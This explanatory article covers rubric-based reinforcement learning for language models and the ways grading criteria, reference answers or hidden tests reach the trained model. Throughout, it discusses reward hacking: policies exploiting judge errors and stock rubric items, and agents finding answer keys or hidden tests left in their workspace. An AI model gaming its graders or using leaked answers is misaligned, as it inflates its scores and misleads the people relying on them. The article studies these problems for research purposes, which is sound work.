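# Leakage of Grading Criteria to the Model in Rubric-Based Training

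## How rubric-based training works and how the criteria can reach the model

Rubric-based training improves a language model at tasks that have no single correct answer, such as giving medical advice or planning a piece of research. The model responds to a prompt, a second language model (the grader) scores the response against a written list of criteria (the rubric), and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually keep the rubric out of the trained model's input. Criteria leakage occurs when the rubric, the grader's instructions or a reference answer (a worked solution that the grader holds for comparison) reaches the model being trained. This is sometimes an accident, but quite often researchers do it on purpose because they think the model learns better that way.

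In mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can use an automatic check of whether a final answer matches the answer key or a program passes its tests. A parent's question about a fever has no answer key, so a rubric takes its place. The rubric breaks the vague idea of a good answer into small requirements that a grader can check one at a time. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made this method common.

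### From criteria to a reward

The model being trained is called the policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule that maps a prompt to a response. The judge is the model that decides which criteria a response meets. Some papers call the judge a "verifier" or "grader".

Suppose a parent writes that a child has had a fever since last night and asks what to do. The rubric for this prompt has three criteria. The response should recommend rest and fluids (weight 5), list the warning signs that call for a doctor at once (weight 3), and state that any fever in a baby under three months needs a doctor (weight 2). The judge returns a yes or a no on each, and the reward is the share of the weight that the response has earned:

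R = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

Given only the prompt, the policy writes a sensible paragraph about rest and fluids. This meets only the first criterion, so R = 5 / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.5. When the same model is given the three criteria below the prompt, with no further training, it meets all of them and scores 1.0. The conditioning gap is the difference between the rubric-conditioned score and the prompt-only score, here 0.5.

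That gap has two possible explanations. The model may have known the warning signs but not that the answer should include them, in which case training might well close the gap. Or the list of criteria may have supplied the content. The criterion about babies under three months contains the fact it tests for, so a model that copies it into the response hasn't shown that it already knew that fact.

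*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula above. The formula needs an adjustment when a rubric also lists faults, and researchers adjust it differently. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to introduce reinforcement learning, with 3 points for a complete step-by-step structure, 6 for explaining the key elements and −7 for confusing the environment with the reward. It adds up the points, including penalties, and divides by the positive total. A response that earns both credits but confuses the environment with the reward gets (3 + 6 − 7) / 9, or 0.22. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead gives credit for each fault that a response avoids and divides by the total of all the weights, ignoring their signs. The same response then gets 9/16,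 or 0.56. An empty response gets 7/16 under this formula, because it avoids the fault, and zero under the earlier one. A policy that has the criteria but not the formula therefore lacks some of the information that determines its reward.

### From rewards to a change in the model

A reward of 0.5 means little on its own. It could be a triumph on a hard prompt and a poor showing on an easy one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the usual algorithm in this field, gets round the problem by comparing the policy with itself. For each prompt it samples a group of responses, often 16, and the judge scores every one. The algorithm then turns each reward into an "advantage":

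A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four responses to the fever question score 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so the advantages are −0.94, −0.94, +0.47 and +1.41. GRPO adjusts the policy's parameters to make the two responses above the mean more likely and the two below it less likely. To limit how far a single batch can move the policy, GRPO clips large changes in probability, and many set-ups also penalise drift away from the original model.

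GRPO applies the same advantage, a single number, to every token (a word or a piece of one) in the response. The update for the response that scored 0.8 contains no information about which sentence accounted for the extra 0.3 or what the response still lacked.

When all the responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) works out this limit for the case where every reward is 0 or 1. One variant of the algorithm, DAPO, discards such groups. Another, Dr. GRPO, still subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. This does not help here, because each reward's difference from the mean is still zero.

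The same reasoning applies to each criterion in a rubric. If all the sampled responses meet a criterion, or none does, it shifts every reward in the group by the same amount, and subtracting the mean cancels it. Suppose the policy mentions babies under three months in one response out of twenty. A group of 16 independent samples will contain no such response about 44% of the time (0.95 to the power of 16), and in those cases the criterion has no effect. If the policy never mentions such babies, training on this prompt provides no signal to start, which makes it tempting to show the policy the list of criteria.

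### Who normally sees what

The table shows the ordinary setup, without leakage. The evaluator scores the finished model on test prompts. It is usually another language model, preferably one stronger than the judge.

| | User's prompt | Response | Rubric | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric writer | yes | no | writes it | often |
| Policy | yes | writes it | no | no |
| Judge | yes | yes | yes | sometimes |
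| Evaluator | yes | yes | usually | sometimes |

Mahmoud and colleagues follow this strictly. Their policy receives only the user's message, without even general instructions, while the judge receives the message, the response and the rubric. The evaluators get the same grading message as the judge, except in one set of comparisons where they rate responses without a rubric.

The policy and the judge can start as the same model. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) trains models to write research plans, and in most cases a frozen copy of the starting model grades the plans, given the question, the reference answer and the rubric. At the start of training, the policy and the judge therefore differ only in the text in their context windows.

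The judge's instructions can also leak. In their grading message, Mahmoud and colleagues instruct the judge that a response must satisfy every part of a multi-part criterion, but need not include every example the criterion lists after "such as" or "including". A policy with this instruction in its input could leave out some of the examples and still meet the criterion.

Anything missing from the policy's row is privileged information, which is available during training but which the policy will not have in use. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a teacher model receives a question and its reference answer while the student receives only the question. The condition about use matters most because users don't supply grading criteria when, for example, they ask a chatbot about a fever.

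### How the criteria get through

The most direct route is the training prompt, where the criteria are generally included on purpose. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Motivation" Can Enhance Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models*, add the scoring rules to the instructions for a set of logic puzzles: 2 points for a correct answer, −1.5 for a readable but wrong one, −2 for one that the checker cannot parse, and a point gained or lost for format. Zhou and colleagues insert some of the prompt's own rubric criteria, which they withdraw as training goes on. These criteria reveal more than the scoring rules, which give away nothing about a puzzle's solution. For example, the criterion "explain key elements: agent, environment, reward" gives away a good part of the response.

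A developer can also deliberately pass on the criteria without changing the policy's prompt, by showing the rubric to a copy of the policy. In self-distillation, a student model learns to match a copy of itself, the teacher, that has extra information in its context. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) uses the rubric as that information. Wang and colleagues do the same, then use the rubric again as the reward. The student never has the criteria in its input, but it trains on token-by-token probabilities from a model that does, and these can carry far more information than one number per response.

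Agents, meaning models that can run programs, open files and search the web, can also find grading material that the test's builders exposed by accident. The builders may leave the reference solution and the hidden tests readable in the agent's workspace, a case that *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) documents, and the agent may find them by going through the files methodically. The answers may also be on a public web page. Agents need files to do their work, so deciding what counts as a leak takes some care. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) has a usable rule: a prompt or environment leaks if it contains answers, reference values or other privileged information that the agent ought to derive for itself. Reference code that the task requires is allowed, unless it gives away the answer. The accompanying scale runs from 0 to 3, with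 a 3 given only when the agent reaches the true answer and passes because of it. If the agent reaches forbidden material that isn't enough for it to pass, the score is 2.

Rubrics and answers can also enter a model's training data, sometimes long before anyone tests the model. This is usually an accident, though developers who want a high score have a motive not to check carefully. Contamination is the general term for test questions, answers or rubrics reaching a model before or during a test. *Glasseek* (2026) separates internal leakage, where the model has memorised benchmark material in training, from external leakage, where it retrieves the answers during the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes test examples entering the training data ("benchleaking") from a developer's efforts to tune a model toward a benchmark without them ("benchmaxxing"). Both can raise a score.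 Guessing what a grader rewards is a form of benchmaxxing, since it doesn't put test examples in the training data.

Contamination is harder to diagnose in rubrics than in answers, because similar wording is only weak evidence of it. Rubric writers legitimately reuse templates, and two unrelated medical questions may both have a criterion about clear language. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) therefore looks mainly for matching prompts, and adds a joint test that flags an item only when its prompt and its rubric both closely resemble those of a test item.

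A policy can also infer the criteria without being shown them, sometimes from the question. Wang and colleagues classify between 11.9% and 34.1% of the criteria in earlier datasets as inferable from the question alone, which they attribute to pipelines that draw the question and criteria from the same content. A model can then earn reward by paraphrasing the question. Wang and colleagues address this by building the question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experimental design.

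A policy can also learn the criteria from the reward over many updates. Yang and colleagues note that rubrics repeat stock requirements such as "well-organized" from prompt to prompt. A policy that learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary earns that credit on every such prompt, whatever the content. The policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes in the same way. If the judge accepts one half of a two-part requirement, a failure that Mahmoud and colleagues describe, then writing only one half becomes the easier habit. Developers do not intend this, but it is not quite an accident either, since reinforcement learning works by finding out what earns reward. Strictly speaking, this is not criteria leakage, because no rubric text enters the policy's input, but it still matters to anyone who relies on hiding that text.

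### Where researchers disagree

Researchers take four positions on whether the policy should see the criteria. Some withhold them completely because users will not supply a rubric and a visible list invites a model to write to the list. Others put the criteria into the training prompt because a policy that never produces a good response has nothing to learn from. A third group shows the rubric to a teacher copy of the model, hoping that the policy will benefit from it while practising under the conditions of real use. A fourth group doubts that hiding the criteria helps much, since the reward passes the rubric's gaps and the judge's errors on to the policy whether or not it reads them. Much of this can be tested. The case for showing the rubric depends on whether the gains last once the rubric is removed, and the case for a teacher copy depends on whether the student starts to act as if it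 had the teacher's hidden information, for example by citing a solution it never saw. Opponents of disclosure need to show that knowing the criteria teaches reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to track. Anyone who compares models by their published scores needs to know how many of the points come from leaked criteria and answers.

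## The case for keeping the criteria hidden

Usually the judge sees the rubric and the policy does not. The argument for this is that hiding the rubric makes the score better evidence of overall quality. A rubric lists only some of the things that make a response good. If a policy meets the criteria without seeing them, that is evidence that its response is good in other ways too. The score is much weaker evidence of this if the policy wrote its response to fit the rubric.

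### Where the arrangement comes from

Gunjal and colleagues define their method so that the policy samples each response from the prompt alone, without the rubric. They did not test whether hiding the rubric helps, since none of their comparison models could read it either. Their results do show that a policy can learn a good deal from criteria it never reads. After rubric training, their small model (Qwen2.5-7B) scored 35.9% on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Training on a judge's overall mark out of ten gave only 23.9%, or 31.7% if the judge also had a reference answer. Rubric training in science also improved results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions that involves no rubric.

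Benchmark builders were already withholding rubrics. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers and graded the attempts on 8,316 criteria. It kept the rubric from the agents "to prevent overfitting to the evaluation criteria", so each agent had to work out from the paper what to replicate.

Newer benchmarks also hide the criteria and add further restrictions. *GameXpert-Bench* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) has agents improve a computer game over six rounds of requests, without access to the criteria, a reference implementation or later human versions of the game. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a replication benchmark that spans several sciences, reruns each submission in a fresh environment without access to the network or the private grading material, so submitted code can't look up the answers either.

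### Ten properties out of forty

Suppose that forty properties matter equally in a response and that the rubric lists ten of them. A policy that is not shown the rubric writes a response with twenty of the forty. On average, the response will have five of the ten listed properties and score 50%, which is also its true quality. The standard deviation of the score is about 14 points on a single prompt, but only 1.4 points on the average of a hundred prompts. The chance that such a response has all ten listed properties is about 1 in 4,600.

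A policy that has read the list can do much better without writing anything better:

| Response | Properties it has, of 40 | Listed properties it has, of 10 | Rubric score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written without the list | 20 | about 5 | about 50% | 50% |
| Aimed at the list, same total | 20 | 10 | 100% | 50% |
| Aimed at the list, nothing else | 10 | 10 | 100% | 25% |
| Written as before, then topped up from the list | 25 | 10 | 100% | 62.5% |

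The last row is the generous case, in which the list actually improves the response. Even there, the score rises by 50 points and the quality by 12.5.

Showing the policy the grading criteria inflates its scores and can also remove the training signal. If every response in a GRPO group covers the ten visible criteria, they all get the same score and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, even if one response has all thirty of the other properties and another has none. If the criteria are hidden, a response with more of the forty properties will tend to have more of the ten that are graded, so each extra property adds 2.5 points on average.

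That average depends on the argument's main assumption, that the ten listed properties are something like a random draw from the forty. On any one prompt, only the listed properties earn reward, whether or not the list is hidden. Training encourages the other thirty only if the lists vary from prompt to prompt in ways the policy cannot predict. Real rubric writers pick obvious properties rather than drawing at random. A response that covers the obvious ones might meet eight of the ten and score 80% while having only twenty of the forty.

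Rubric writers also try to pick what is important. If the ten listed properties carry most of the value, a response aimed at them loses little, and the case for hiding them weakens. There is some evidence that the minor criteria matter. When Gunjal and colleagues trained on the essential criteria alone, the HealthBench score was 34.9%, against 37.2% with the full rubric, though this is a small difference on one test. Writers also don't always know what is important. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to the less essential criteria. Their panel of experts was a language model playing five roles, so the count is only a rough guide.

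The argument for hiding the criteria would fail if the rubric listed all forty properties, because writing to the list would then be the same as writing a good response. Rubrics for open-ended tasks are far from complete. The ones that Gunjal and colleagues generated average 7.5 criteria per question. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 20 to 43 human-written criteria for each of 101 research prompts, which is a much better sample of the relevant properties but still leaves some out.

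The table also leaves out anything the policy might learn from practicing with the list, whether that is how to write better responses later or how to game its graders.

Some evidence suggests that models treat a list as the limit of the job. Chen and colleagues put 19 to 27 bugs into each of 50 game levels and asked agents to repair them. One prompt listed every bug, while the other described only some of the symptoms, mostly matters of taste, and included a warning that there were other problems. The scores of 17 combinations of model and agent software spanned about 13 points with the full list and about 38 without it. Weaker models often failed to find the unlisted bugs, and some models found bugs but left them alone because they weren't listed. GLM 5.2 found that a game's enemies had stopped working, treated repairing them as beyond "minimal changes", and scored 26.9 on a level where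 it had scored 100 with the full list.

This test covered debugging and used automatic checks instead of a rubric, and an agent that leaves unlisted code alone may be doing what its employer wants. The gap was also smaller for stronger models (7.6 points for Claude Opus 5, against 32.8 for the weakest case, Hy3). But the comparison shows that a full list of problems can hide large differences between models, since these models looked nearly equal until they had to find the problems themselves.

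In many tasks, the important skill is noticing what nobody mentioned. Sharma and colleagues separate explicit requirements from implicit ones, which a well-informed person would expect to be met without asking. The leading research agents met less than 68% of the criteria on average, largely because they missed implicit context and reasoned poorly about what they had retrieved. *KWBench* (2026) tests whether models recognise problems in professional work unprompted, using 15 criteria per task. Showing a model those criteria would reveal the problem it is supposed to recognise.

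### A grader that knows more than the candidate

Withholding the rubric also preserves the judge's information advantage over the model, which may be very important when the judge is the weaker of the two. Developers often want a cheap model to grade a stronger one, sometimes on problems that neither can reliably solve. In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) tried to close this gap by giving the grader information that the candidates lacked, such as a worked solution, a description of an image or guidelines for rating responses to a particular prompt.

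The models in their experiments are long out of date, but the design is still instructive. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, the grader picked which of two responses people preferred. Guidelines raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 88.1% to 94.4%. This is the least convincing of their results, because a model had derived many of the guidelines from rated responses that apparently came from the benchmark itself. On Vibe-Eval, which has 269 questions about images, a grader with privileged information agreed more closely with the average of five human raters than a single human rater did. Most of the improvement came from the reference answer.

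The largest gain came on olympiad mathematics, where experts compared 136 pairs of solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation with the experts' ratings rose by 0.37, to 0.71, when its prompt included the worked solution. A simple program that checked only the final answers reached 0.60, so some of the benefit came from having the right answer to compare against and some from being able to follow the steps.

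Zhou, Arnold and colleagues then gave some of the same material to the models being tested. They had a model turn each worked solution into three hints, with instructions not to reveal the final answer. On mathematics problems that Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro had each solved less than 10% of the time, the three hints raised accuracy from almost zero to about 80%. One or two hints separated the models well, but with all three the two Gemini models were almost level again. The hints also changed the ranking. Without hints, GPT-4o did at least as well as Gemini Pro, but with them it finished more than 30 points behind Flash. The hints were a reasonable way to make an extremely hard test informative, but a score obtained with the grader's material largely measures how well a model uses that material.

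Better judges still need the answer key. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had cheap and frontier models grade answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. With the full marking standard, the two groups gave nearly the same scores. Lin then removed parts of the standard for 12 of the questions and measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers (1 would mean that the judges are interchangeable). Reliability was 0.880 with the full standard and 0.888 with only the official answer. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628, and the judges gave scores that were higher by 7.4% of full marks. No human marked these answers, so the study measured the judges' consistency but not their accuracy.

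For exam questions, the official answer accounts for nearly all of the effect. Medical advice seems to be different, since the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues made a better training reward than comparison with the reference answer. But a rubric often contains the answer too. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, instructs rubric writers to use "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" instead of "Calculates the length of side AB". Its rubrics should cover the ideal response so fully that a reader could reconstruct the answer from them.

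One of the rubrics published by Gunjal and colleagues is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The criteria state the formula, the full result (780 mEq), the reason for giving only part of it at first, and the recommended dose (about 150 mEq). A judge needs very little medical knowledge to apply these criteria. If they leaked to the policy, it would also need very little medical knowledge to meet them.

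### Marking schemes in mathematics contests

Human examiners have the same problem, and some think secrecy is the wrong solution. *Against exploitable rubrics*, by the contest coach Evan Chen (writing as vEnhance, 2024), discusses the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which sets six problems worth seven points each. Under the traditional scheme, which Chen describes as strict, a solved problem earned 7 points, a nearly complete solution 5 or 6, and real progress on an unsolved problem only 1 or 2. If a problem had two halves, either half might earn 2 points and both together 7. Newer schemes tend to split the seven points into chunks and add them up.

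The difference affects how a contestant should spend the day. Suppose one contestant solves half of every problem, and another solves two problems completely and gets nowhere on the rest. Under the strict scheme, the first gets 12 points and the second 14. If each half is worth 3 points, the first gets 18 and wins. Chen calls a rubric exploitable if knowing it encourages contestants to do something other than solve as many problems as they can.

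He publishes the marking schemes for his own contest, the USEMO, because he believes contestants can gain nothing from them. He would hesitate to publish the IMO's. One scheme from 2018 gave a point for proving that a certain value was impossible, and his first thought as a coach was that he would have to tell his students to collect points like that.

On this view, secrecy makes up for weaknesses in the rubric, and a sound rubric doesn't need it. This is one coach's opinion, without data, but it fits rubric-based rewards uncomfortably well. The usual reward is a weighted sum, so it gives credit for each criterion separately, much like the newer olympiad schemes. Developers could make it stricter, for example by giving no credit unless a response meets the essential criteria. But that would be harder to apply to a worried parent's question, because an answer to it can't be complete in the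 way a proof can.

Chen also observes that seeing 100 past rubrics by the same person is about as useful as knowing the rubric. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset, a single model, GPT-4o, wrote the rubrics for about 20,000 questions. The policy never reads them, but it receives rewards based on them throughout training, which is how reward hacking can develop even when the rubrics are hidden.

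### Criteria that belong in the task

One objection to hiding the criteria is that some cannot be inferred from the prompt, so training rewards lucky guesses. This does happen. *Relic* (2026), which presents a system for teams of coding agents, includes an audit of CooperBench, a benchmark in which agents add pairs of features to existing software. The audit found 38 kinds of mismatch between the public instructions and the hidden tests, affecting 183 of the 652 pairs. One task specified support for JSON and CSV files, but the tests also required YAML. Another named a parameter "compress", but the tests used "compression". A third specified error handling, and the tests required the exact words "Editing failed".

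The auditors had an interest in the outcome, because they were using CooperBench to evaluate their own system. Their system passed 79% of the pairs they kept and only 15% of the excluded pairs that had an official verdict. Even so, anyone can check examples like these against the instructions, and for 111 of the pairs the auditors found a definite defect, not just an ambiguity.

A criterion like the one about YAML is harmful in training. If a sampled response happens to support YAML, GRPO makes that response more likely, and over many such prompts the policy learns to add things nobody asked for.

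The remedy is to correct the prompt, which can be done without showing the policy the rubric. *Relic* says that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". A task requirement settles a choice that the prompt would otherwise leave open, such as a file format, a parameter name or a word limit. It belongs in the prompt because even a skilled policy could not infer it. A grading criterion checks whether the response does well what the prompt already asks for, and it can stay hidden. If the parent with the feverish child needs an answer in Spanish, the prompt has to make that clear. Mentioning the warning signs is a fair hidden criterion, because a competent nurse would do so unasked. The same is true of the rule about babies under three months, at least when the parent has not given the child's age.

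*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives rubric writers a test with two conditions. A criterion should follow from the instruction or the type of task, and substantively different good responses should be able to meet it. The second condition rules out requiring the exact message "Editing failed", since an equally good error message in other words would fail. Starace and colleagues similarly divided information between the agent and the judge in *PaperBench*. They gave the agent a sheet of clarifications from a paper's original authors where the paper was unclear, and gave only the judge a separate sheet with any further reference information it needed.

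Hidden criteria that can be inferred from the prompt need not be harder to meet than stated ones. In *OCTAVE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 180 browser games, each with six requirements stated in the prompt and four that a developer could infer from it. Across 11 combinations of model and agent software, the games met 33.2% of the stated requirements and 32.5% of the hidden ones. This is not a controlled comparison, because the two sets contain different requirements. About a fifth of the attempts also produced no gradable game and scored zero on both sets, which narrows the gap between the two figures. Still, if the agents could only guess at the hidden requirements, they should have done much worse on them.

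The hard cases are those where reasonable people disagree about what the prompt implies. As an example of an implicit requirement, Sharma and colleagues suggest that a good explanation of a medical treatment also mentions "side effects or costs". Nearly everyone would expect side effects, but whether costs should be included depends on who is asking and in which country. A policy trained against a hidden criterion about costs will learn to mention them to everyone. Adding a request for costs to the prompt would make the reward fair, but the policy would then train on prompts more explicit than the ones its users write.

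## The case for showing the criteria to the model during training

Hiding the criteria works only if the policy sometimes meets them anyway. If its answers to the fever question never mention babies under three months, it never earns reward for that criterion, and training cannot reinforce the behaviour however long it runs. This looks wasteful to researchers who favour disclosure, because the judge's rubric already contains the missing information.

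Methods that show the model grading information differ in how much they reveal. Zhang and colleagues keep the scoring rules, which are the same for every question, in the prompt throughout training. Zhou and colleagues show the model the criteria for the particular question, but remove them early in training.

### Stating the scoring rules in every prompt

Zhang and colleagues, who developed motivation-enhanced reinforcement finetuning (MeRF), object that in ordinary training the model learns about the reward only from the responses it happens to produce. If the best response would earn 10 points but no sampled response comes close, the model has no way to learn that 10 points are possible and may settle for a smaller reward it has already found. Yet whoever programmed the reward could usually describe it in a few lines of English, and language models are good at following descriptions.

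The main test used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each islander is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The model has to work out which islanders are knights and which are knaves from their statements. The prompt gives the point values described earlier, includes a worked example of a total score and ends with a reminder to "consider the evaluation rules".

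With these values, a well-formatted wrong answer earns −0.5 and a well-formatted correct one earns 3. A model that has never solved a puzzle can get the reward of 3 only by luck. In one early response from ordinary training, the model considers a single statement and then lists all five islanders as knights. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it was optimizing for the format points.

The training set had 4,500 puzzles with three to seven islanders, and the test set had 700 others, some with two or eight. The test prompts did not include the scoring rules. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an average accuracy of 0.13 before training, 0.51 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.63 after MeRF. MeRF was more accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning with all six models tested, by between 0.03 and 0.15. On puzzles with eight islanders, more than any in the training set, it raised a 14-billion-parameter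 model's accuracy from 0.42 to 0.65.

The results in mathematics are less impressive. Average accuracy over four test sets rose from 33.4% to 36.8%. One of those sets was the 2024 AIME competition, which has 30 problems, and the difference there was a single problem.

This benefit is a little surprising, because the rules did not help the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to exploration during training. GRPO needs at least one good response in a group, and a small increase in the model's success rate can make that much more likely. If a model solves a puzzle 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts will contain a correct solution about 34% of the time. At a success rate of 8%, this rises to 49%. Halfway through training, the MeRF model was already more likely to solve a puzzle at least once in eight attempts than the ordinary model was at the end. Making the ordinary model's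 sampling more random produced similar variety but no reliable improvement, so the rules seem to direct exploration as well as widen it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried false rules, with every score reversed, so that the prompt appeared to reward wrong answers. Accuracy fell and training became unstable at first, but the model recovered and finished ahead of one trained the ordinary way. It also outperformed a model given accurate but incomplete rules, which described only the correctness score, though a model given accurate and complete rules did best.

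Their explanation is that the model learned either to ignore the stated scores or to read them backwards. Either way, much of the benefit can't depend on the scores being right. The reversed rules still list everything that affects the reward: whether the answer is correct, whether the checker can parse it, and whether it follows the required format. Perhaps the model mostly needed to know what counted, and a few rounds of reward were enough to teach it whether each item raised or lowered the reward.

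### Showing the rubric, then withdrawing it

A developer could disclose much more from a medical rubric. Zhou and colleagues' method, rubric-scaffolded reinforcement learning (RuscaRL), is based on scaffolding, an idea from educational psychology. In scaffolding, a teacher helps a learner with a task that is slightly too hard and withdraws the help as the learner improves.

For each training prompt, the program samples a group of eight responses, as ordinary GRPO would, but first adds some of the rubric to the prompt. It lists the criteria as points to include and points to avoid, with an instruction not to mention them in the response. The responses in a group get different amounts of help. In a group of G responses, the share of the rubric that response number i receives is

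share within the group = (G − i) / (G − 1)

In a group of eight, the first response gets the whole rubric, the last gets none of it, and the rest get evenly spaced shares in between. The program rounds each share to a whole number of criteria and chooses which ones to include at random. The fever question has three criteria, so its eight prompts would contain 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 of them.

The judge scores every response against the full rubric, regardless of how much of it was in the policy's prompt. Suppose the policy scores 1.0 when the prompt includes all three criteria, 0.8 with two, and 0.5 with one or none. If no prompt included any criteria, all eight responses would score 0.5 and the policy would learn nothing from them. If two prompts include all three criteria, two include two, and four include one or none, the mean score is 0.7. The two best responses then get an advantage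 of +1.41, the next two +0.47, and the remaining four −0.94.

When responses in a group get different amounts of help, those with the most will tend to win. *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving every response in a group the same temporary advice, written by a stronger model, so that differences in reward reflect the responses. But Zhou and colleagues found that uneven help worked best, beating both giving the full rubric to all eight responses and giving it to none. They credit the variety that uneven help produces within the group, which GRPO learns from.

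The help also declines over time, following an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve:

share over time = 1 / (1 + e^(α(t − t₀)))

Here t is the fraction of training completed, t₀ is the point when half the help is gone, and α determines how suddenly it goes. The program multiplies this share by the one for the response's place in the group. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, t₀ is 0.2 and α is 125, so the help drops sharply. The share is 92% when training is 18% complete, 50% at 20% and 8% at 22%. With 4,500 prompts, five passes through them and 64 prompts per step, training takes about 350 steps, so nearly all the help disappears within about 25 steps around step 70. The policy trains under ordinary conditions, with the rubric hidden, for roughly the last three quarters of the run.

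Zhou and colleagues compared this schedule with several others. A linear decline, which still shows half the rubric halfway through training, did worse, as did curves based on powers of the time remaining. Keeping full help throughout did much worse. Their explanation is that prolonged help makes the policy fit its responses to the criteria at the expense of the user's request.

The rubric can also be withdrawn too early, before the policy has used it enough, or too suddenly, which makes training unstable. The best midpoint for the withdrawal varied with the model, from t₀ = 0.1 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.3 for a small Llama model. Zhou and colleagues report that RuscaRL beat hidden-rubric training over a wide range of settings and lost its advantage only at extreme values. They ran these comparisons on HealthBench, where they also got their main result, so tuning may explain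 a little of it.

### Sampling with the rubric, learning without it

GRPO makes a good response more likely given a prompt. When the policy wrote the response with the rubric in view, that prompt could be either the one it had, with the criteria attached, or the plain one a user would send. Zhou and colleagues use the plain one. If the policy mentions young babies because the criteria included it, the update makes the policy more likely to mention them when it sees only the user's question.

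This choice interferes with a standard part of GRPO called the importance ratio. During training, the policy learns from responses that a slightly older version of it wrote. To correct for the difference, the algorithm weights each token by a ratio:

ratio = (token's probability under the current policy) / (token's probability under the policy that wrote it)

GRPO's clipping also applies to this ratio. The correction is valid only if the denominator is the probability of the text under the process that generated it. In RuscaRL, that process was the older policy with the rubric in its prompt.

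Suppose the older policy begins the sentence about young babies with probability 0.9 when it can see the criterion and 0.01 when it can't. The table shows the ratio for this token at the start of an update, when the current and older policies are still the same. It also gives the scores Zhou and colleagues obtained with each version on two medical tests, HealthBench-500 (500 HealthBench prompts they kept out of training) and LLMEval-Med (a separate benchmark).

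| Where the rubric appears in the ratio | Ratio in the example | HealthBench-500 | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| In neither part (RuscaRL) | 0.01 / 0.01 = 1 | 56.4 | 65.3 |
| Only in the bottom part | 0.01 / 0.9 = 0.011 | 44.8 | 53.8 |
| In both parts | 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 | 45.7 | 55.7 |

Statistical theory favours including the rubric only in the denominator, which gives an unbiased estimate of how to improve the policy when it doesn't see the rubric. But without the rubric, the policy would hardly ever write the sentence about young babies, so the estimate gives that sentence about a hundredth of the usual weight. Tokens that the rubric made less likely get very large weights, which make the estimate noisy. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low score to this noise. The example suggests that the small weights matter too, because they nearly cancel what the model was supposed to learn from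 the rubric.

Including the rubric in both parts gives a full-strength update, but it teaches the policy to write the sentence when the criterion is in view. Leaving it out of both gives a full-strength update on the plain prompt. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a true correction. It only stops the policy from moving too far from its own recent behaviour without the rubric. In practice, the policy copies the better of its assisted responses and moves away from the worse ones. *P^2O* (2026), which does something similar with improved prompts for hard problems, calls this context distillation, in which the model absorbs the effect of extra text in its prompt and no longer needs the text.

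Ordinary training with a hidden rubric scored 52.0 on HealthBench-500 and 56.5 on LLMEval-Med. Both of the more principled versions scored lower. RuscaRL therefore outperforms hidden-rubric training only in the version with the weakest theoretical justification.

After the rubric is removed, all three ratios are the same, so the gap of more than 10 points must come from roughly the first quarter of training. That is a surprisingly large effect for such a short phase. Zhou and colleagues report no measure of spread for this comparison, so a replication would be useful.

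In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) also had trouble with the uncorrected version, which samples with a hint and updates without it. They argue that it no longer follows the gradient of any consistent objective and is much less stable when rewards are rare. Their method keeps the hint in both parts of the ratio and uses hints only when the model has failed a problem on every attempt. It improved on GRPO by an average of 1.2 to 2.0 points across three models, so keeping the hint in both parts, which scored only 45.7 in the table, can work in other conditions.

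*Off-Context GRPO* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Without the correction, the updates grew too large and the reward eventually collapsed. Using the theoretically correct ratio prevented this. *P^2O* takes a middle course by dropping the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two prompts. In *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025), off-policy hints of this kind slowed learning at first, but learning sped up after about 100 steps and the model eventually outperformed ordinary GRPO.

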